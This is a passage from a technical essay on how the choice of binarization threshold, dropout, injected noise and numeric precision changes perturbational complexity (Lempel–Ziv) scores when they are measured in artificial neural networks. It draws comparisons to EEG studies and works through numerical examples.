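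Ordinary binary dropout provably leaves the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer's activity infinite. The mask has some probability of leaving every unit on, and the activity then carries infinite information about the input, which is enough to make the mutual information infinite overall. The same holds for any other random pattern of on-off masks, unless the masks always cut the layer off from the input, in which case the mutual information is zero.

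Continuous dropout works under mild conditions. It multiplies each unit's activity by a random number that can take any value in a range. Gaussian dropout draws the numbers from a normal distribution centred on 1. Information dropout draws them from a log-normal distribution whose spread the network learns to adjust for each input.

Adilova and colleagues found compression during training with Gaussian dropout in two networks that classify handwritten digits and one that classifies small photographs. Estimates from binned activity showed no compression in these networks. With information dropout, some networks showed compression, but a small one apparently did not. The researchers question the link between compression and good performance on new data, but describe their experiments as preliminary.

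Here too, silent units need special treatment, because multiplying their zero output by a random number still gives zero. Adilova and colleagues therefore handle zero and nonzero outputs separately in their proof.

PCI doesn't require finite mutual information, so binary dropout can still provide a threshold, but the proof shows that its noise doesn't really hide small responses. At q = 0.1, a unit with an activity of 1 and no noise in its inputs outputs either 0 or 1.1111. If a weak pulse raises its activity to 1.001, the possible outputs become 0 and 1.1122, and a single nonzero value is enough to reveal the pulse. A percentile-based test misses the pulse only because it ignores the exact values. With Gaussian dropout, both 1.1111 and 1.1122 could occur without the pulse, so small responses are hard to detect.

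Gaussian dropout with a standard deviation of one third has the same variance as binary dropout at q = 0.1, but it almost never reduces a unit's activity to near zero, so its lesions would be far less severe. However, training with binary masks never exposes a network to this kind of noise, so the argument from training would be weaker.

### Language models trained without dropout

That argument doesn't apply to many current language models, because their developers no longer use dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT and Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with different dropout rates, and the models trained without dropout performed best. Developers usually train large models on each text only once, which gives the models little opportunity to memorize it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*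 (2025) reports a similar result for an older type of recurrent network, whose prediction error was 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it.

Developers' reports show the same trend. NVIDIA used no dropout in the models described in *Nemotron-H* (2025), *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) doesn't mention dropout in the architecture and training settings for its 550-billion-parameter model. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama-style models no longer document whether they use dropout, so an experimenter may not find a training dropout rate to copy.

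Dropout could return to language model training. Vasylenko and colleagues continued training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, with dropout on texts of 4,000 tokens. The model could then find a hidden fact in texts 64 times as long. Elhoushi and colleagues recommend layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random and can save up to 25 percent of the computation in training. A model trained with layer dropout could provide trials in which different layers are missing, but removing a layer would be a much larger lesion than silencing scattered units.

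For a model trained without dropout, switching it on introduces a new disturbance, and the choice of q is as arbitrary as the size of injected noise. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) needed variation between runs to detect false answers. They ruled out methods based on dropout training because many popular models don't include dropout, and added small random numbers to the activity in the later layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. The model's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 24.1 percent with the noise and 23.6 percent without it, so mild additive noise can make trials differ without making this model worse at the task.

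## How the threshold changes the score of one response

Injected noise, varied inputs and dropout would each give a network a different significance threshold, and the threshold can change the score even when the response stays exactly the same. A response of four units over four time steps is small enough to check by hand:

| Unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
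| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |

The experimenter reads all the units at step 1, then all the units at step 2, and so on. (The units are already in order of activity, so sorting the rows would change nothing.) Three thresholds give three different strings:

| Threshold | String | Ones | Lempel–Ziv count | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1000010000100000 | 3 | 4 | 1.44 |
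| 1.2 | 1000110011100111 | 9 | 5 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1000111111111111 | 13 | 4 | 1.44 |

The threshold of 1.2 gives the highest raw count but the lowest score after normalization by source entropy. A random string of sixteen digits would contain more patterns with nine ones than with three or thirteen, so the five patterns found at 1.2 score lower than the four found at each of the other thresholds. The highest and lowest thresholds give the same score, although one table is mostly zeros and the other mostly ones.

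The count and the score can also move in the same direction. At a threshold of 2.25, the string repeats every five digits, the count is 4, and the score drops to 1.01. At 0.6, only two cells differ from the table at 1.2, but the count rises to 6 and the score to 1.67.

All these scores are above 1 because the string is short. For 16 digits, the score is the count divided by four times the source entropy. Source entropy is never more than 1, so any such string with a count of at least 4 scores 1 or more. Raising the threshold to 7 leaves a single 1 in the table, which gives a count of only 3 but a score of 2.22. Casali's entropy floor would not exclude this case, since a single 1 in 16 digits has a source entropy of 0.34. The example therefore shows how a score can change with the threshold, but not how much it would change in a recording of realistic size.

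### How long a response lasts

The threshold also determines how long a fading response seems to last. Suppose a unit's response starts at 1 and shrinks by 10 percent at every step. It stays above a threshold θ for about ln(1/θ) / ln(1/0.9) steps:

| Threshold | Steps above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.0078 | 46 |
| 0.00000012 | 151 |

The last two thresholds are the gaps between 1 and the next larger number in bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point. If the experimenter used these gaps as thresholds, switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit would make the same response seem more than three times as long.

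Each tenfold reduction in the threshold adds another 22 steps, however low the threshold already is. A fading response therefore has no natural duration that a more sensitive measurement would reveal. It ends only when rounding or noise hides it or the recording stops.

The score changes much less than the duration in this case. At all three thresholds, the unit's row in a 200-step recording is a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, with a Lempel–Ziv count of 3. The normalized score falls from 0.23 to 0.15 and then 0.14 only because the share of ones changes. Duration matters more when units fade at different rates, because the threshold then changes which units are active together.

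### Opposite errors

Casali expects local or repetitive responses to score low, and a badly chosen threshold can make other responses look like either kind. A threshold that is too high removes the weaker parts of a widespread response and leaves a small, simple pattern, as if the network were poorly integrated. In a network without noise, setting the threshold too low fills the table with ones, as if every unit did the same thing.

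A threshold that is too low has the opposite effect in a noisy system, because it admits random ones, which score near 1 by themselves. Suppose a pulse activates every unit strongly for the first fifth of a long recording and has no effect afterwards. This response is about as simple as possible, and without noise its score is close to zero. Now add independent, normally distributed noise to every cell. For a very long string, the score would be approximately:

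| Threshold (standard deviations of the noise) | Spurious ones after the response ends | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 percent | 0.09 |
| 1.64 | 5 percent | 0.29 |
| 0.84 | 20 percent | 0.61 |
| 0 | 50 percent | 0.82 |

A false-positive rate of 5 percent raises the score of this trivial response almost to the clinical cutoff of 0.31, and a rate of 20 percent puts it among the scores of people who are awake. Real noise is smoother, so it would raise the score less.

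Lowering the threshold therefore tends to raise the score of a simple response in a noisy system and lower the score of a complex response in a noiseless one. In the noiseless system, however, the score could rise sharply just before the table fills with ones and the score becomes undefined. This is because swapping ones and zeros doesn't change the score, so a table with a single 0 scores as high as one with a single 1, about 3 or 4 at the size of a human recording.

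### Measurements in brain recordings

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how the threshold affects the PCI of an artificial network. Researchers have compared binarization rules on brain recordings, mostly of spontaneous activity, but conventions vary there too. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* splits each signal at its median and calls this standard practice, whereas *Entropy, complexity, and spectral features of EEG signals in autism* uses the mean amplitude. *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'* (2013) recommends caution because the result depends on the threshold, the sampling period and the length of the recording.

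Large differences in complexity between brain states seem to remain when the threshold changes. Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, recorded 30 volunteers before, during and after three hours of deep anaesthesia. They binarized each channel's amplitude at its mean. Complexity fell by about 0.26 under anaesthesia, on a scale where a shuffled signal scores 1, and returned to its starting level just before the volunteers regained consciousness. Other thresholds gave similar changes in complexity.

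Finer comparisons are less secure. Mesa-Rodríguez, Estevez-Rams and Kantz (2025), in *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain*, analysed brain scans of 153 people during four tasks. For each of 360 regions, they estimated how much structure the binarized signal had, compared with what its unpredictability would suggest. They then replaced the mean threshold with the median, or with two thresholds that sort the signal into three levels:

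| Change from the mean threshold | Rank correlation across regions |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.86–0.93 |
| Three levels | 0.62–0.79 |

Using the median instead of the mean as the threshold changed the overall order of the regions little, but it could still reverse individual results. In the motor task, nine movement-related regions had more structure than expected under the mean threshold, and only six of them still did under the median. Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement when three levels are used partly to the short recordings, because a larger alphabet needs more data.

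These correlations suggest that the choice between mean and median matters little, but both rules put the threshold near the middle of the signal's values. For PCI, the possible thresholds range from rounding error to the largest fluctuation over many inputs, so the choice of threshold matters much more.

A threshold near the middle of the signal's values can also miss fast activity. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* warns that splitting the signal at its mean or median may bias the estimate towards slow oscillations. *EEG Multiscale Complexity in Schizophrenia During Picture Naming* explains that a median threshold neglects fast components, and instead uses smoothed versions of the signal as thresholds. These rise and fall with the slow wave, so the fast oscillation keeps crossing them. PCI-ST drops the single threshold for the same reason.

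Another option is to use no threshold. *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013) replaces each short stretch of the signal with the order of its values, such as "rising" or "falling, then rising". In one brain recording, this version detected changes that the usual Lempel–Ziv complexity missed with both 2 and 16 levels. But the order of values doesn't depend on their size, so in a network without noise this version has the same problem as PCI-ST.

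Montoya and colleagues (October 2026) used only a median threshold, so they did not compare binarization rules. But they found that persistent activity went with low complexity, which helps explain why the sampling period matters, since values sampled close together are usually more alike. In one person's recording, complexity was higher and neighbouring values were less alike with the eyes open than with them closed.

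This resemblance, the autocorrelation, is easy to measure without binarizing the data. Montoya and colleagues recommend checking it before reading a deeper meaning into a complexity score. For PCI, an experimenter could compute the autocorrelation of the unbinarized response. If two networks have the same autocorrelation but differ in complexity at one threshold, the difference must come from something else, such as the relations between units or the threshold.

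The effect of a binarization rule is hard to isolate when the measures being compared also differ in other ways. In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) gave ten volunteers ketamine in doses too low to make them unconscious. PCI, computed with the usual bootstrap and 99th percentile, did not change significantly (0.53 before the drug and 0.55 during it). The complexity of spontaneous activity, computed with a threshold at the mean amplitude, rose slightly but significantly.

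The difference between the thresholds could contribute to this result, but so could the difference between an evoked response and spontaneous activity. Farnes and colleagues also calculated PCI from estimated cortical sources but the spontaneous measure from only nine scalp channels. They suggest that spontaneous complexity rises when brain activity becomes either noisier or more complex, while PCI rises only when it becomes more complex. Finding out how much the threshold contributes would require applying both rules to the same recordings.

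### A controlled comparison in weightless networks

In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (November 2026), Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues changed the thresholds and kept the data the same. They studied classifiers that store bit patterns in memory instead of learning numerical weights. Before such a network reads an image, software compares each pixel with several thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the pixel reaches. With 784 pixels and six thresholds per pixel, an image becomes 4,704 bits.

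Coutinho and colleagues added or subtracted 0.1 at random from every pixel of 100 images of handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted the bits that changed:

| Placement of thresholds | Average number of bits changed | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 51.62 | 1.1 percent |
| Concentrated around each pixel's average | 613.16 | 13.0 percent |

A perturbation of the same size changed about twelve times as many bits when the thresholds were close together around common values as when they were evenly spaced. In the example, four thresholds lie between 0.758 and 0.842, so adding 0.1 to a pixel at 0.75 takes it from below all four to above all four. About 81 percent of the pixels in the test images are exactly 0, and a change of 0.1 is too small to lift them past the lowest of six evenly spaced thresholds, which is about 0.143.

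The spacing of the thresholds also affected accuracy. With concentrated thresholds, one network's accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on clean images to 10.1 percent on perturbed ones, about what guessing among ten digits would give. With evenly spaced thresholds, the same design scored 94.2 percent on clean images and 94.3 percent on perturbed ones.

These bits encode the network's input, not an evoked response, and Coutinho and colleagues did not measure PCI. Unlike a count of changed bits, a complexity score depends on how the bits are arranged. But the study shows that where the thresholds are placed can matter far more than the size of a disturbance.

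Coutinho and colleagues also calculate how many thresholds lie close enough to the input for a small change to cross them. A similar check would be useful for PCI, such as counting the cells whose response is within 10 percent of the threshold. If there are many, a small change in the threshold could alter much of the table. In the four-by-four example, lowering the threshold from 1.2 to 0.6 changes two of the 16 cells, or an eighth of the table.

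### Comparing the substitutes

The ways of replacing a brain's baseline differ in what they treat as noise, and each leaves something for the experimenter to choose:

| Method | What it treats as noise | What the experimenter sets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a matched run | Nothing | The smallest difference that counts | At a threshold of zero, every unit the pulse reaches counts |
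| Dividing by the score of a matched run | Ordinary activity without the pulse | The level that counts as active | A pulse can change the whole table without changing the ratio |
| Rounding differences | Effects of batch size | Number format and batch sizes | The threshold changes greatly with the format |
| Injected noise | Random numbers added to the activity | Size and location of the noise, number of trials | More trials lower the threshold, and noise can open closed routes |
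| Variation across inputs | Differences between ordinary inputs | The set of inputs and the multiple of their spread | Similar inputs give low thresholds, and many small changes can go unnoticed |
| Dropout | Effects of randomly silencing units | Number of masks, and the rate if training didn't use dropout | Masks block routes, and silent units can have a threshold of zero |
| Counting state transitions | Fluctuations before the pulse | The penalty for baseline transitions and the signal-to-noise filter | With a constant baseline, weak responses score as high as strong ones |

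The thresholds can be very far apart. The examples used for each method have different assumptions, but they all fit a unit with an activity or a spread of about 1. Applied to the response that starts at 1 and shrinks by 10 percent a step, they give these durations:

| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Steps above it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit rounding gap | 0.00000012 | 151 |
| bfloat16 rounding gap | 0.0078 | 46 |
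| Injected noise (σ = 0.1, 100 trials) | 0.043 | 30 |
| Dropout (rate 0.1, 150 trials) | 0.10 | 22 |
| Paraphrases of one prompt | 0.3 | 11 |
| Varied prompts | 3 | 0 |

Every row is correct, but each threshold tests for something different. The response is detectable for 151 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, but it is never large compared with the differences between varied prompts. A PCI published without its threshold could refer to any of these tests.

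### When the ranking of two networks reverses

An arbitrary threshold can change which of two networks scores higher, so it matters more than if it raised or lowered all scores together. The ranking reverses wherever their curves of score against threshold cross, and it stays the same if one network scores higher at every threshold.

The curves can cross even if the responses have exactly the same shape. Let network A give the four-by-four response, and let network B give the same response at half the strength. Network B's score at any threshold is then network A's score at twice that threshold:

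| Threshold | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.01 |

B appears more complex at a threshold of 2.25 and A appears more complex at 1.2, although they differ only in strength. Whenever a network's score rises with the threshold over some ranges and falls over others, a weaker copy of the network can score higher or lower than the original, depending on the threshold.

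Changing the threshold can also reverse the ranking of two responses that fade at different rates. Suppose one unit's response starts at 1 and shrinks by 20 percent a step, while another's starts at 0.12 and shrinks by 5 percent. At a threshold of 0.1, the strong response lasts about 10 steps and the weak one about 4. At 0.0078, the strong one lasts about 22 steps and the weak one about 53. A network with strong, brief responses could therefore seem more active than one with weak, lasting responses at a high threshold, but less active at a low one.

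The networks' ranking can also reverse when their curves don't cross, if each network has its own threshold, such as one set by its noise tolerance. Their scores are then taken at different thresholds, so the network with the lower curve can still have the higher score.

### Reporting a range of thresholds

The most direct remedy is to compute the score at many thresholds and publish the whole curve. It makes sense to halve the threshold each time, because a fading response gains the same number of steps with each halving. Starting from a response of 1, it takes only 23 halvings to reach the 32-bit rounding gap and 7 to reach the bfloat16 gap. The experimenter can reuse the same recording for every threshold, so this adds little work.

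If the ranking of the networks is the same along the whole curve, it doesn't depend on the experimenter's choice of threshold, just as with a range of noise levels. If the ranking changes, the experimenter can still report the range of thresholds over which each network scores higher.

It would be better to show the share of ones beside each score, and leave out nearly empty and nearly full tables, than to reduce the curve to its highest point or its average. The highest point may come from a nearly empty table. In the four-by-four example, a threshold of 7 gives a much higher score than a threshold of 1.2 because it leaves only a single 1. The average depends on where the range of thresholds starts and ends.

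The thresholds should be multiples of each unit's variation over a published set of inputs, because rescaling a network would otherwise shift its curve of score against threshold sideways.

### Fixing the share of ones

An experimenter could instead set each network's threshold so that a fixed share of the table's entries are ones. Networks A and B would then get the same score, because halving a response also halves the threshold that gives that share. Source entropy would also be the same for every network, so any difference in score between tables of equal size would come from how the ones are arranged.

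A median split is the most common version of this, and *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* points out that it makes the source entropy 1. Half ones seems too many for an evoked response, though. In the ketamine study, the average source entropy was 0.6, which corresponds to about 15 percent ones, and one standard deviation either side gives roughly 8 to 24 percent. Using 15 percent would therefore make a network's table more like a human one, but it would not make the scores comparable.

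Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues object to the median because it removes real differences in how much time signals spend above their averages. The objection is stronger for PCI, since the share of ones is meant to show how much of the network responded. The median fixes that share, so a pulse that barely disturbs the network produces as many ones as a pulse that disrupts it completely.

The method also fails if only 5 percent of the cells respond, because any threshold that marks 15 percent of cells as active must include some with no response. Choosing a separate threshold for each unit would be worse, because it would give units the pulse never reached as many ones as the units it affected most. A single threshold for the whole table at least preserves the difference between a local response and a widespread one.

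Fixing the share can therefore help show whether two responses have differently arranged patterns, but it can't show whether the responses are large enough to matter. A matched run needs to establish that first.

### Comparing with shuffled responses

Several studies of spontaneous activity divide the Lempel–Ziv count by the count for a shuffled version of the same binary signal. *Informativeness of Auditory Stimuli Does Not Affect EEG Signal Diversity* shuffles each channel's digits in time. Mashour and colleagues shuffle every row of the table separately and average over 50 shuffled copies. They tried other ways of shuffling and found similar differences between wakefulness and anaesthesia.

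Dividing a string's count by the average count of its shuffled versions corrects the scores of short strings, because the shuffled versions are equally short. With a threshold of 7, the four-by-four table has a single 1 and a count of 3, and dividing by source entropy gives a normalized score of 2.22. Moving the 1 through all sixteen positions gives an average count of 3.3, so the table's score becomes 3/3.3, or 0.91. For small networks or brief recordings, dividing by the shuffled average seems clearly better than dividing by source entropy.

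In a very long string, shuffling the whole table gives almost the same result as dividing by source entropy, because both compare the table with a random one that has the same share of ones. If the original threshold was too low, both the original and shuffled tables contain too many ones, and dividing one count by the other doesn't correct the error. A table with a single 1 can score 0.91 without being a complex response, so the experimenter still has to exclude nearly empty tables.

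The choice of shuffle determines what the comparison tests. Shuffling each row in time keeps the number of ones in each unit but breaks up long runs. Almost any response that switches on, lasts for a while and fades will seem simple by comparison, just because it is continuous. Shifting each row by a random amount, and moving digits that run off the end back to the start, would keep nearly all of these runs and change only the timing between units. This would better test whether units respond in a coordinated way, though nobody seems to have tried it with PCI on an artificial network.

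Shuffling works best when repeated over a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the experimenter can divide the table's count by the average count for its shuffled copies, which removes most of the distortion from short strings and unequal shares of ones. If the ranking of two networks still reverses as the threshold changes, the reversal comes from how their strong and weak responses are arranged, and a score at a single threshold would not show it.
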